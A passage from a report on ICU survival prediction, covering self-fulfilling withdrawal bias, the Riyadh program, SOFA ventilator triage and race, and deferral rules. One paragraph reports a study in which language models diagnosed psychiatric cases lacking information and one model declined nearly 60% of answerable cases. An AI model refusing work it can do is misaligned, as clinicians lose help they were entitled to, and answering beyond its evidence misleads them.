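We cannot work out q from the deaths of the 60. If none of them would have survived, q is 0 and the answer is 16%. If they were sicker than the 40 but one in ten would still have survived, the answer is 22%. If they had the same prospects as the 40, q and the answer are both 40%. The woman once said she would accept weeks of intensive care for a 20% chance, so the difference between 16% and 22% could decide whether she gets it.

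Researchers call an estimate for a stated treatment "prediction under intervention". One way to calculate it is to give extra weight to the patients whose treatment continued. If doctors continued treatment for one in five patients of a certain kind, each of those patients counts as five, to also represent the four whose treatment stopped.

This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' decision and the patient's chances. If doctors continued treatment for the one patient because she had squeezed a nurse's hand, and nobody recorded it, her outcome is a poor guide to how the other four would have fared with continued treatment. The method also fails if doctors never continued treatment for patients of that kind, because then there is nobody to count. Schoeffer and colleagues found both problems in their data.

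Randomly assigning patients to continued treatment or withdrawal would avoid these problems but would be very hard to justify ethically. Data from countries where withdrawal is rare can help, though Elmer and colleagues caution that doctors there may still treat patients less intensively when they expect a poor outcome. Expert judgments are slow to collect, taking 1,032 expert-hours for one hospital's patients, and they are beliefs about recovery rather than observed outcomes.

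Developers also have to define "continued treatment" specifically, because the chance of survival may differ between another week on a ventilator and another month with dialysis. Until they have better data, they could at least calculate the estimate for several plausible values of q. Reporting "16% to 22%, depending on how many patients would have survived if doctors had not stopped treatment" would be more honest than reporting 16% alone.

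### What the display should include

The screen should show which treatment an estimate assumes and how often doctors withdrew treatment from the patients in the training data. For the patients in the example, it could read:

"Of 100 similar patients, 16 left hospital alive. Doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment from 60, and all 60 died. The chance of survival with continued treatment may be higher than 16%."

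Developers don't always know how often doctors withdrew treatment. *Predicting 30-day mortality in intensive care unit patients*, a 2023 study of patients with stroke, reports that data protection rules prevented the researchers from establishing the exact rate. They excluded likely withdrawals, using a definition from earlier research, and got similar results, which is some reassurance. But excluding those patients cannot show whether any of them would have survived. If developers don't know the withdrawal rate, the display should state that it is unknown.

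Reporting standards have not required developers to say much about how treatment and predictions affect each other. *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a review of cardiovascular studies, found that researchers often described treatment in too little detail for others to judge how it had affected the predictions. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting prediction models, does not require developers to explain how predictions might change treatment and so affect the model's later performance. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a 2026 checklist for AI in palliative care, does list the self-fulfilling prophecy as a hazard. Schoeffer and colleagues want developers to report how they counted patients with unknown outcomes, why they chose that method and which of its assumptions they could check. These details belong in the model's documentation, since a doctor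 at the bedside has no time to read them.

No study in this report tested whether a note about withdrawals changes what clinicians do. The cancer doctors who learned that a model's training data included no patients like theirs mostly kept the treatment they had chosen, so a note may not be enough. It could also encourage withdrawal if clinicians took "doctors withdrew treatment from 60" to mean that withdrawal is the normal choice. The display should therefore also give the reasons for withdrawal where the records allow. If 40 of the 60 patients had refused long-term life support, their deaths are weak evidence about the prospects of a woman who wants to continue treatment.

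## Should a system ever call treatment futile or recommend stopping it?

A note about past withdrawals of treatment leaves the decision to the people at the bedside. Some systems go further and classify a patient as someone who will die, rank her for a ventilator, or show how many doctors would stop treating her. Each of these comes closer to calling treatment futile than a probability does.

Doctors use "futile" in two senses. In the first, treatment cannot achieve its goal. For example, chest compressions cannot save a patient who has bled to death from a torn artery that nobody can repair, because there is no blood to move. Medical facts are enough to establish this kind of futility. In the second, treatment cannot achieve a goal worth having, so someone has to decide what is worth having. ICU Management & Practice (2005) describes the resulting disputes, in which physicians argue that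 only they have the expertise to judge, and patients reply that medicine has no authority over questions like what chance of success is "worth it".

Suppose a patient could put the burden of treatment, C, and the benefit of surviving, B, on the same scale. If p is her chance of survival, continuing is worthwhile for her when p × B is greater than C, or p is greater than C ÷ B. A patient who thinks three weeks of intensive care are one-fiftieth as bad as survival is good should accept them for any chance above 2%, while one who thinks they are one-fifth as bad needs a chance above 20%. If both have a 5% chance, the first should continue and the second should stop. Software that recommends stopping for both relies on an assumed value of C ÷ B for each patient, which the doctor cannot see.

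### "Will die"

The Riyadh Intensive Care Program came close to giving such verdicts in the 1980s. Chang, Jacobs and Lee (1988), in *Predicting outcome among intensive care unit patients using computerised trend analysis*, describe how it worked at a military hospital in Saudi Arabia. Staff calculated each patient's APACHE II score every day. The program then raised the score by up to 10%, depending on how many organs had failed and for how long. A score of 30 on the second day of failure in two organs became 30 × 1.067, or about 32. The program predicted death in any of these cases:

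- The adjusted score was above 35.
- It was between 31 and 35 on the first day and had not fallen by more than 2.5 points by the second.
- On a later day, it was above 27 and had risen by more than 2.5 points since the day before.

The program made no prediction for the other patients. Chang and colleagues had chosen these cutoffs so that no survivor among their first 100 patients met them. They then tested the program on the next 210, of whom 72 died. It predicted 37 of the deaths and made no false predictions. Of the 173 patients for whom it made no prediction, 35 died.

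Doctors did not use the predictions to decide whether to withdraw treatment during the study, but they could still have stopped treating some of the patients predicted to die, which would have made those predictions come true. Chang and colleagues mention one case in which the program did affect care. Clinicians had judged a man's prognosis hopeless, but the program gave them a reason to continue full treatment, and he survived.

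*Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients* (Chang, Lee and Jacobs, 1989) then compared the program with two doctors and the unit's nursing sisters, who classed patients every day as "will die" or "outcome unknown". The program again made no false predictions of death, while the clinicians' error rates ranged from 7.7% to 16.7%. A later review, *Outcome prediction for the individual patient in the ICU*, seems to describe the same comparison, in 227 patients, but gives the clinicians' range as 11% to 17%.

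The program may have made fewer errors than doctors mainly because it predicted few deaths. In *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis* (1992), Jacobs, Arnold and colleagues ran the program on the records of 1,155 patients from a teaching hospital. Of the 209 patients who died, consultants had considered the outcome hopeless for 115, while the program identified only 31, a sensitivity of 14.8%. Doctors who named only the patients they were surest about would probably make fewer mistakes too.

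The program also made three false predictions of death in this larger group. Jacobs and colleagues report a specificity of 99.8%, meaning that the program avoided predicting death for nearly all the survivors. A family who has heard that a relative "will die" needs to know how often that prediction is wrong, which specificity does not measure. The program predicted about 34 deaths (31 correctly and three falsely), so about 9% of its predictions of death were wrong. That error rate is within the range of the doctors and nurses in the earlier comparison.

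Jacobs and colleagues suggest that a change in the unit's antibiotic policy may explain the three errors, which all came late in the series. If so, the program had learned who died under the old treatment and kept predicting those deaths after the treatment improved. The researchers did not want to recommend such programs for general use without a careful explanation of what the predictions mean and how they can be dangerous.

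### What a record of no errors proves

Even before those three errors, the program's record could not show that its predictions were safe. Suppose a fraction p of its predictions of death are wrong in the long run. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent predictions is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest p that is reasonably compatible with a perfect record. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

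In their 1988 paper, Chang and colleagues used the rule to put the long-term risk of a false prediction at 1.4%, or 3 ÷ 210. But 210 was the number of patients in the test, and the program predicted death for only 37 of them. The other 173 could not have produced a false prediction of death, so the limit for those predictions is 3 ÷ 37, or about 8%.

Another measure is the false positive rate, the share of survivors the program would wrongly class as dying. Its limit depends on the number of survivors. The table gives both limits for three tests. The second test comes from *Outcome prediction for the individual patient in the ICU*, which reports that the program predicted 109 of 290 deaths among 831 patients without an error.

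| Test | Predicted deaths | Errors | Share of "will die" predictions that could be wrong | Survivors | Share of survivors the program could class as dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 patients | 37 | 0 | up to 8% | 138 | up to 2.2% |
| 831 patients | 109 | 0 | up to 2.8% | 541 | up to 0.6% |
| 1,155 patients | about 34 | 3 | up to 21% | 946 | up to 0.8% |

Clinicians want much lower rates than these. Steinberg, Callaway and colleagues (2019), in *Prognostication after cardiac arrest*, asked 640 of them, mostly senior doctors, what false positive rate they would accept when a prediction leads to withdrawing treatment from patients who might otherwise have recovered, and 56% said 0.1% or less. To support a claim of a rate that low, a program would need to make no false positive predictions in about 3,000 patients who recovered.

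The predictions were correct for all 413 Korean and Italian cardiac arrest patients with two or more unfavourable signs, but even this result falls short of that standard, because the true error rate could still be about 0.7%. A doctor can reasonably act on evidence this strong if the patient would have wanted her to, but it does not justify a screen that reads "no chance of recovery".

Most of the clinicians (59%) would also accept an error rate of at most 1% for the opposite mistake, continuing treatment in patients whose injuries were irrecoverable but unrecognized. No tool in this section comes close to meeting both demands. In the 1992 test, doctors who continued treatment whenever the program left the outcome open would have done so for 178 of the 209 patients who died. Loosening the cutoffs would reduce that number but produce more false predictions of death. Steinberg and colleagues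 say that current methods may be unable to achieve the error rates clinicians want.

The clinicians did not agree on the rates either. Palliative care specialists accepted more false positives for withdrawal than others did, and clinicians with under five years' experience accepted fewer than those with over ten. So whoever sets the cutoff for a "will die" label is making a value judgment about which mistake is worse. A 2026 guideline on prolonged seizures, *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus*, makes that judgment explicit. Its panel, which included a patient representative, agreed that most patients and surrogates would find a false prediction that led to death far worse than a long period of uncertainty. The panel also recognized that people's values vary greatly.

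Chang and colleagues gave a fair reply to these objections in 1988. They pointed out that doctors already withdraw treatment based on their own experience, which nobody can define or measure, and that doctors' decisions are self-fulfilling, just as a computer's would be. If the clinicians' error rates in the 1989 comparison are typical, requiring a 0.1% error rate from software holds it to a standard that no doctor meets.

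The comparison is still incomplete, because a doctor who thinks a patient will die has not yet decided to stop treatment. She can examine him again the next day, ask a colleague and talk to his family, and she will correct some wrong predictions that way. Software gives the same prediction for every patient with the same data, so if its predictions are wrong for people on a new antibiotic, they will be wrong in every hospital that installs it.

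### Priority bands

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states prepared to ration life support using the SOFA score, which was not designed for that purpose. Their crisis standards of care would apply when a disaster left too few ventilators or intensive care beds. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* cites a survey in which 20 of 26 ventilator policies used the score. Most plans divided the scores into bands and would have treated the patients with the lowest scores first.

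The bands differed between states, so the same patient, with the same chance of survival, could get a different priority depending on which state's rule was used. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared three influential versions. A patient with a score of 8 was in the second-highest priority band under the systems developed in Pennsylvania and New York, but in the highest under Maryland's. A patient with a score of 12 was in the lowest band in Pennsylvania and New York, and in the second-lowest in Maryland.

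Low priority for a ventilator was not supposed to mean that treatment was futile, only that someone else was more likely to benefit, though the difference may not matter to a patient who doesn't get one. Miller and colleagues examined 111,885 stays in intensive care from 2014 and 2015, before the pandemic. About half of the patients with scores of 12 or more, the lowest-priority band in Pennsylvania and New York, left hospital alive, so a doctor who took "lowest priority" to mean that such patients would die even with treatment would often be wrong.

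#### How well the bands predicted death

Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, tested the score on 7,660 patients who needed life support at 22 hospitals in the American Midwest between March 2020 and March 2022. They sampled the patients so that 90% had COVID-19, to imitate a severe surge. None of the hospitals had to ration. The researchers fitted their models on patients from 12 hospitals and tested them on patients from the other 10.

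In those ten hospitals, the AUROC was 0.54 for the SOFA score and 0.51 for New York's bands. Adding age raised it to 0.62. The figure of 0.66 in the paper's abstract comes from the hospitals where the researchers had developed the model. In this group, a lottery would have been about as good as New York's bands at saving the patients most likely to survive, and it would have been easier to explain.

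The score did better in *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction in Patients* (Fayed, Patel and colleagues, 2022), which measured an AUROC of 0.883 in 320 COVID-19 patients at one hospital. But larger studies that measured the score before patients went on a ventilator, when a triage team would need it, mostly agree with Hermsen and colleagues. *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)* cites an AUROC of 0.59 for scores from the 48 hours before intubation. *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model* summarizes a study of 15,112 patients from 86 American centres in which the score distinguished survivors from non-survivors poorly, and less well than age alone.

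One reason may be that severe COVID-19 often damages the lungs much more than other organs, so a score that counts failing organs varies little between patients. Everyone in these studies was also very ill, and with any score, it is harder to rank people who are all in serious danger than to tell them apart from people who are not.

Leaving out age also predictably made the score overstate risk for younger patients and understate it for older ones. In Hermsen and colleagues' test hospitals, a model based on SOFA alone predicted that 13% of life-support episodes in patients under 40 would end in death or a transfer to hospice, but only 5% did. For patients over 80, it predicted 14%, and the actual figure was 31%. The older patients had slightly lower SOFA scores on average, so the bands would have tended to favor them.

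Many states dropped age from their plans after federal civil rights officials warned against denying care based on stereotypes or judgments about a person's worth. Hermsen and colleagues argue that age belongs in the score because it helps predict survival, and that federal law allows this use. Others may think it unfair to give older people lower priority even if the prediction is right. Both positions are respectable, but a patient's band doesn't show which one the rule's writers chose.

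#### Race

Miller and colleagues found that Black patients were less likely to die than White patients with the same SOFA score. In the top band of the Pennsylvania system, 2.7% of Black patients' stays ended in death, compared with 3.8% of White patients'. The difference was larger between patients within the same hospital. The score's kidney component seems to be part of the cause. It relies on creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, and Black patients have higher average levels than White patients with equally good kidney function. Black patients are also more likely to have long-standing kidney disease, as Hermsen and colleagues note, and this raises the score much as sudden kidney failure does.

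The gap in predicted risk is only about a percentage point in some bands, and a doctor who saw it as a probability might hardly notice, but a cutoff can magnify it. If high creatinine gives a Black patient a score of 6 instead of 5, she drops from the top priority band to the second in Pennsylvania. In a severe shortage, only the top band would get intensive care. Miller and colleagues estimated how many Black patients would lose their place this way by raising the cutoff for them until the odds of death among eligible Black and White patients were equal. They had to raise it by two points, which affected up to 2,601 of 16,688 stays (15.6%).

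That estimate is the worst case across three systems and several levels of shortage. The Black patients were almost eight years younger on average, which explains some of their better survival. A smaller difference remained after adjustment for age, chronic illness and diagnosis. In some of the middle bands, Black patients died slightly more often than White patients, but this difference could be due to chance.

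Studies of COVID-19 patients support this. In *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, a study of 2,320 people in Connecticut, Black patients had greater odds of scoring 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black patients, but no significant difference in in-hospital deaths. Hermsen and colleagues found that adding age reduced the overestimate for Black patients only slightly.

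*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports that, like SOFA, a later version of APACHE and another common score predicted too many deaths, most notably among African American and Hispanic patients. Their AUROCs, which measure how well a score ranks patients by risk, showed no systematic pattern by ethnicity, so a hospital that checked only AUROCs within each group would have missed these overestimates.

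### What colleagues would do

The Amsterdam tool that Thoral and colleagues published in July 2026 predicts doctors' decisions instead of patients' outcomes. Thirty-six intensive care doctors from two hospitals, including ten still in specialist training, each read 25 invented cases and chose whether to continue life-sustaining treatment, continue it for a trial week, or withdraw it. The researchers used the 900 choices to work out how much weight the doctors gave to each of twelve criteria, such as age, frailty and whether the patient would accept future disability.

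For a real patient, a doctor fills in the twelve criteria. The tool adds up the weights to get one score for continuing treatment and another for a time-limited trial, with withdrawal fixed at zero. It converts each score s to eˢ and reports each option's share of the total as the percentage of colleagues who would choose it. In Thoral and colleagues' example, only 9% would continue. The screen also colours each criterion green or red to show which way it shifts the decision.

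The table uses the published weights to show how the percentages change. It starts with a slightly frail 70-year-old who is not improving. His doctor expects him to be left with mild heart problems, moderate lung damage and moderate disability, which he might find acceptable. Each other row changes one thing about that case.

| Case | Continue | Try for a week | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 56% | 35% | 9% |
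| The patient is 85 | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| The doctor expects severe lung damage and severe disability | 21% | 53% | 26% |
| The patient would probably find future disability unacceptable | 13% | 32% | 55% |

The patient's values matter most here, as they should. The effect of age is harder to interpret. Doctors may withdraw treatment from an 85-year-old more readily because they think he is less likely to survive, or because they think he has less to gain if he does. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot show why the doctors considered a criterion relevant.

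A doctor could easily overlook that several of the entries are her own predictions. If she is too pessimistic about the patient's lungs and brain, the share of colleagues who would continue falls from 56% to 21%. She may then feel that her colleagues have confirmed her pessimism, when they have only responded to her predictions without seeing the patient.

The percentages are also less reliable than they look. "9% of intensivists" is an equation's estimate, not a count, and it may describe a case that nobody in the experiment judged. The equation's fit implies that it assigned an average probability of about 45% (a geometric mean) to the option a doctor chose, compared with 33% for guessing among three. Fewer than half of the 75 doctors invited took part. The invented cases did not name a disease, and doctors treating real patients would be unlikely to decide without knowing it.

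#### Information or pressure

The tool does give a doctor accurate information about how her colleagues would decide. If she plans to withdraw treatment and sees that 56% of them would continue, she has good reason to check whether she has overlooked something or is weighing frailty differently from them. Doctors rarely get that kind of feedback, and many would struggle to say how they weigh such criteria. The tool could also help a junior doctor challenge a senior one.

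But the percentages contain no evidence about whether the patient will survive. A doctor who has noticed that her patient is stronger than yesterday should not change her mind because 91% of colleagues, who know only twelve entries, would not continue treatment unconditionally. She might do so anyway, since she may one day have to defend an unusual decision to a family, a hospital committee or a court. Thoral and colleagues recognize that the tool could reinforce majority opinion, and hope to limit this by showing the percentages without advising the doctor to follow them. However, a majority as large as 91% may still feel like a recommendation to her.

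The majority may also choose differently from the patients it decides for. Thoral and colleagues cite similar experiments in which members of the public were more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal. So the tool could pull a doctor towards treatment her patient would refuse, or away from treatment he wants.

Nobody has yet tested how the display affects decisions. Researchers could ask doctors to judge written cases, then show some of them the real percentages, some a false majority, and some only the colour-coded criteria. If doctors shifted their judgments as much towards the false majority as towards the real one, the tool would be adding pressure. If the criteria alone led them to reconsider just as often, hospitals could leave out the percentages and keep most of the benefit.

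### The case for verdicts

Supporters of firmer outputs can point to how arbitrary current practice is. *Burying our mistakes*, an article on severe brain injury, cites a study in which the proportion of patients withdrawn from life-sustaining treatment within three days of admission ranged from 30.4% to about 92%. Differences in how badly patients were injured may explain some of that range. But the article also reports that one of the strongest predictors of stopping treatment is the doctor's view that severe disability is likely, and that doctors tend to be too pessimistic, so whether a patient lives may depend on which doctor is on duty. A published rule would at least treat similar patients alike, and critics could examine it.

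Verdicts might also spare people suffering. Chang and colleagues wrote of "therapeutic abuse", the needless prolonging of death by treatment that has no hope of working, and of the distress it causes relatives. They thought much of doctors' moral difficulty came from knowing they could be wrong. *Human side to death computer* (Coakley, 1994), an intensive care doctor's letter to a newspaper, called unnecessary intensive care "both costly and inhumane". A daughter might plausibly find it easier to live with her mother's death if she had not had to decide to stop treatment, though none of the studies here measured this.

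The remaining argument is that stopping treatment earlier could free intensive care beds for other patients. Chang and colleagues calculated that if staff had withdrawn treatment as soon as the program predicted death, and each patient had died within a day, the hospital would have saved 249 of 1,653 days in intensive care, or 15%.

That argument became public in August 1994, when Guy's Hospital in London was trying out the program. The Independent reported that Dr Bihari, who had to cut a £3.3 million budget by 3% to 7%, said it would help his staff "identify those patients who should have their treatment stopped". *Computers do not decide to stop life support*, a letter in the same newspaper defending the unit, replied that doctors and families make these decisions and that the program was one source of information among many.

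Both statements can be true, but the program's calculations alone cannot justify the word "should." Its cutoffs described who had died in Riyadh and did not include what a patient wanted or what a bed cost. Someone at Guy's had to add both before a prediction could become a reason to stop treatment. If money is part of the reason, a person ought to tell the family so, and a label reading "will die" makes it easier to leave money out of the explanation.

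Consistency is a limited argument for letting a system call treatment futile, because a consistent rule can still be wrong. The SOFA bands, for example, would have consistently underrated young patients. Hospitals can get much of the benefit of consistency without a verdict by giving every team the same estimate and requiring a second opinion before anyone withdraws treatment unusually early. A verdict may also only hide the burden on staff and families. Someone still has to turn off the ventilator, and if the family later asks why, they cannot examine an answer like "the computer classed her as futile."

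For these reasons, a system should not call treatment futile in the sense of not being worth having, and should not recommend stopping it. It would be more useful to report past survival and the uncertainty around it, such as "In 109 earlier patients with scores like this, none survived. The true chance of survival could still be as high as 3%." A doctor can explain this to the family, who can then decide what it means to them.

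Two kinds of output are easier to defend. A system can prompt doctors to wait, for instance until a sedative wears off, because they can still stop treatment later. Waiting has drawbacks that some patients would not accept, so doctors should be able to overrule the prompt. A system could also compare an estimate with a limit the patient set herself, which for the woman on the ventilator was a 20% chance of survival. "The estimate is 12%, below the 20% she mentioned" uses her values instead of a programmer's. The comparison still depends on the estimate being right and on her not having changed her mind, so doctors should discuss it with her daughter before deciding.

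### What the law requires

European and American rules are both meant to keep a person in charge, but neither prohibits a system from calling treatment futile or recommending an end to it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and until December 2, 2027 for most other high-risk systems.

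In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, is not binding and covers which products the agency regulates, not how doctors should use them. The agency has said that clinicians may be unable to review a recommendation independently when a decision is urgent. Software that does not qualify for the exemption is legal if its maker meets the rules for medical devices.

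Under such rules, a doctor using the Riyadh program could check its simple arithmetic by hand and could always overrule it. But checking that a score rose from 26 to 29 would not tell her that the cutoff came from 100 patients at one hospital, or that a new antibiotic had made the cutoff out of date. Her right to overrule the program protects patients only if she has some way of knowing when to use it.

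## When should a system withhold its estimate and leave the judgment to the clinician?

When a survival estimate is likely to be wrong, software could warn the doctor by withholding it. Researchers call this deferral, and the Riyadh program used a crude form of it by making no prediction for most patients. Newer systems defer according to one of two rules, which can lead to opposite decisions for the same patient.

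### Two rules for deferral

In selective prediction, the system gives an answer only if its confidence, c, reaches a threshold, τ:

answer if c ≥ τ; otherwise defer

*Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) describes the trade-off with two measures. Coverage is the share of cases that get an answer, and risk is the average error among those cases. Raising the confidence threshold τ lowers coverage and, if the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, also lowers risk.

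*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to diagnosis. The AI system was right about 475 of 546 emergency admissions. With a threshold of 0.70, it kept 269 cases and was right about 265 of them (98.5%). It deferred on the other 277, which included 67 of its 71 errors and 210 correct diagnoses, so doctors would have lost about three correct diagnoses for each error they were spared.

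Learning to defer also takes the clinician's accuracy into account. The standard method comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. The system estimates its own expected error for a patient and the clinician's, and applies this rule:

defer if the clinician's expected error < the model's expected error

Suppose a model and a group of clinicians each predict whether 100 patients will be alive in six months. The model's confidence is accurate, and the threshold for selective prediction is 80%. The last two columns show whose answer is used under each rule.

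| Patients | Model wrong | Clinicians wrong | Selective prediction | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with ordinary pneumonia | 10% | 15% | Model | Model |
| 20 under heavy sedation | 15% | 5% | Model | Clinicians |
| 20 with a rare muscle disease | 35% | 45% | Clinicians | Model |

Across 100 patients, the model alone would make 16 mistakes and the clinicians alone 19. With selective prediction, the model answers for only 80 patients and makes 9 mistakes, so its error rate falls from 16% to 11%. But the clinicians make another 9 mistakes about the patients with muscle disease, whom the model leaves to them. The total is 18, which is worse than using the model for everyone. Learning to defer lowers the total to 14.

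#### Confidence in a probability

These rules were designed for yes-or-no answers, and selective prediction can fail badly when the output is a probability. If "confidence" means the chance of the more likely outcome, an estimated 50% risk of death has the lowest possible confidence, even though it may be exactly right.

A common way to score a probability is to subtract it from the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) and square the difference. If a patient's true risk is q and someone states p, the expected score is:

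(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part of the expected score measures how wrong the stated probability is. The second part comes from chance and is the same for the model and the doctor. If the true risk is 50%, a model that states 50% has an expected score of 0.25, and a doctor who states 70% has a worse score of 0.29. Learning to defer would keep the model's better estimate, while selective prediction with an 80% threshold would hide it. The selective rule would also show only the most extreme estimates, including those most likely to make doctors consider stopping treatment.

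A prognostic system should therefore withhold its estimate and leave the judgment to the clinician when the estimate is unreliable, as with the range of 10% to 55% for the woman on the ventilator. Uncertainty about whether the patient will survive is not a sufficient reason by itself.

Researchers have begun to test selective prediction, in which a model withholds some of its estimates, on deaths in hospital. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) compared models on data from 54,473 intensive care stays. Models that raised fewer false alarms among the patients they made predictions for generally abstained on more patients. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) describes a method for predicting three-month mortality. The method improved one measure of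 selective performance by 151% over an earlier model, but its probabilities were no better calibrated, so a system can get better at choosing which patients to give an estimate for without showing more reliable percentages.

Chatbots may fail to defer even when they are allowed to. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), most of the language models tested still gave a diagnosis in more than 60% of psychiatric cases that experts thought lacked enough information. One model that abstained more often also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases that had enough information. The models included small ones such as Gemma-3-27B, and today's best may do better. Even so, a hospital should test whether its system abstains in the right cases before relying on an instruction to "answer only if you are sure".

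#### With the estimate or without it

Learning to defer usually assumes that the model decides the cases it keeps. In end-of-life care the clinician decides every case, so the useful comparison is between the clinician's judgment with the estimate and without it:

withhold if the clinician's expected error without the estimate < the clinician's expected error with it

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested a similar choice on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. For each finding, the system chose between the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist with the AI's help. The best version was right 97.5% of the time, compared with about 92% when any one of the three options was used for every finding. The classic method, which could choose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist, did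 no better than the AI alone.

The 97.5% comes from the most successful of many versions. The researchers also had to treat the radiologists' readings as one person's, because different radiologists had read different images. Still, the result suggests that knowing when advice helps a clinician may be more valuable than knowing whether the clinician or the machine is better.

### The records that learning to defer needs

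To learn a clinician's expected error, developers need the data available to the model for each past patient, the outcome, and what the clinician predicted without seeing the model's estimate. Hospitals have plenty of patient data but rarely have these unaided predictions. Sun and colleagues found only one suitable public dataset of X-rays, and note that researchers usually simulate the human readers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists missing expert answers and changes in experts' behaviour among the problems its theory does not cover.

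Doctors also seldom record a probability of death for dying patients, and once a hospital displays a model's estimate, any probability they do record may reflect it. In the Indiana pilot, for example, doctors graded each patient's risk only after receiving a message that the patient was at risk.

The outcome may also be missing, as it was for more than half of the cardiac arrest patients in the records Shen and colleagues used. Nobody can calculate the model's or the doctor's error for those patients, even though correct deferral matters most for them.

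Judgment also varies between clinicians, and the same clinician's accuracy can change within hours. In *Identification of Dutch hospital inpatients with possible palliative care needs*, nurses and physicians answered the "surprise question", which asks whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a set period. Their answers differed for 21% of patients, and for 26% of those aged 70 or over. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system adjusts to such changes, but they tested it on simulated experts.

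One of the few suitable datasets comes from a Dutch teaching hospital. In *The simple observational critical care studies*, a student, a nurse and a physician each predicted independently, within three hours of a patient's arrival in intensive care, whether the patient would die. The analysis covers 827 of 1,010 patients, which is enough to compare the three groups overall but too few to show how well each group judges unusual patients. If 20 of the patients had a rare disease and the physicians were wrong about five of them, their true error rate for that disease could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

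### Do clinicians add information when they disagree?

Deferring to clinicians helps only if they have information that the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the model's cannot show whether they do, because a clinician might notice an important sign and still be less accurate overall.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such extra knowledge. The test pairs patients whose recorded data are nearly identical, then randomly swaps the doctors' decisions within the pairs. Suppose a doctor admits one patient with internal bleeding and sends home another with the same risk score. If she was guessing, swapping her decisions should not, on average, change how well they match the patients' outcomes. If her real decisions match the outcomes better than nearly all the swapped versions, she was probably using information that the score lacks.

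Emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with internal bleeding used information that a risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than they were. But the score used only nine inputs, so the doctors had more room to add information than they would with a model that uses the whole patient record.

#### Responses to 1,830 mortality alerts

*We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck et al., 2026) describes how hospital doctors responded when they could reject a model's warning. The model flagged inpatients with a score of at least 25%, and the alert encouraged a goals-of-care conversation. Between December 2020 and December 2024, doctors responded to 1,830 alerts and disagreed with 15.7% of them. They disagreed more often when patients were younger, were less severely ill, or had certain diagnoses such as COVID-19.

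The researchers compared two ways of narrowing the list of high-risk patients. One kept only patients whose doctors agreed with the alert, and the other ignored the doctors' opinions and raised the threshold to 50%. Both predicted death within 30 days poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.57. For a yes-or-no flag, that means they flagged only about 10 to 14 percentage points more of the patients who died than of those who survived. Requiring agreement flagged more of the patients who died, but also more survivors.

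These results don't show that the doctors' judgment was nearly worthless. Every patient already had a score of at least 25%, so the model had removed the easy cases. The doctors had also seen the alert before they answered, and some may have clicked "agree" because a conversation seemed worthwhile, not because they expected the patient to die within a month. But if agreement led to limits on treatment that hastened some deaths, it may have looked more accurate than it was.

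When doctors agreed, they or their colleagues were much more likely to document a goals-of-care conversation, refer the patient to palliative care or change the resuscitation order. Saleska and colleagues call agreement critical for prompting these steps, but doctors may have agreed about patients they already planned to talk to. Statistical adjustment cannot rule this out unless the records include the doctors' earlier plans.

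A hospital should let doctors reject such an alert, but should not treat a rejection as good evidence that the patient will live. The 15.7% amounts to about 290 alerts in four years, or six a month, few enough for a colleague to review.

#### Asking only when the answer matters

*Improving End-of-Life Screening in the Emergency Department With Collaborative Artificial Intelligence* (Haimovich, Erion-Barner and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' judgments with a model called GEST, then combined the two. Doctors in one emergency department answered the question "Would you be surprised if this patient died in the next 6 months?" for 3,479 patients aged 65 or over, of whom 13.3% died in that time.

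The model did somewhat better than the doctors. At a cutoff where it predicted the same share of deaths as they did (83.8%), it correctly predicted survival for 61.5% of the survivors, compared with their 50.8%. Adding the doctors' answers to the model raised the AUROC only from 0.79 to 0.80. The average calibration error fell from about 4 percentage points to 1, but some of that gain may come from fitting a new equation to one hospital's patients, which tends to correct the percentages for that hospital even without the doctors' answers.

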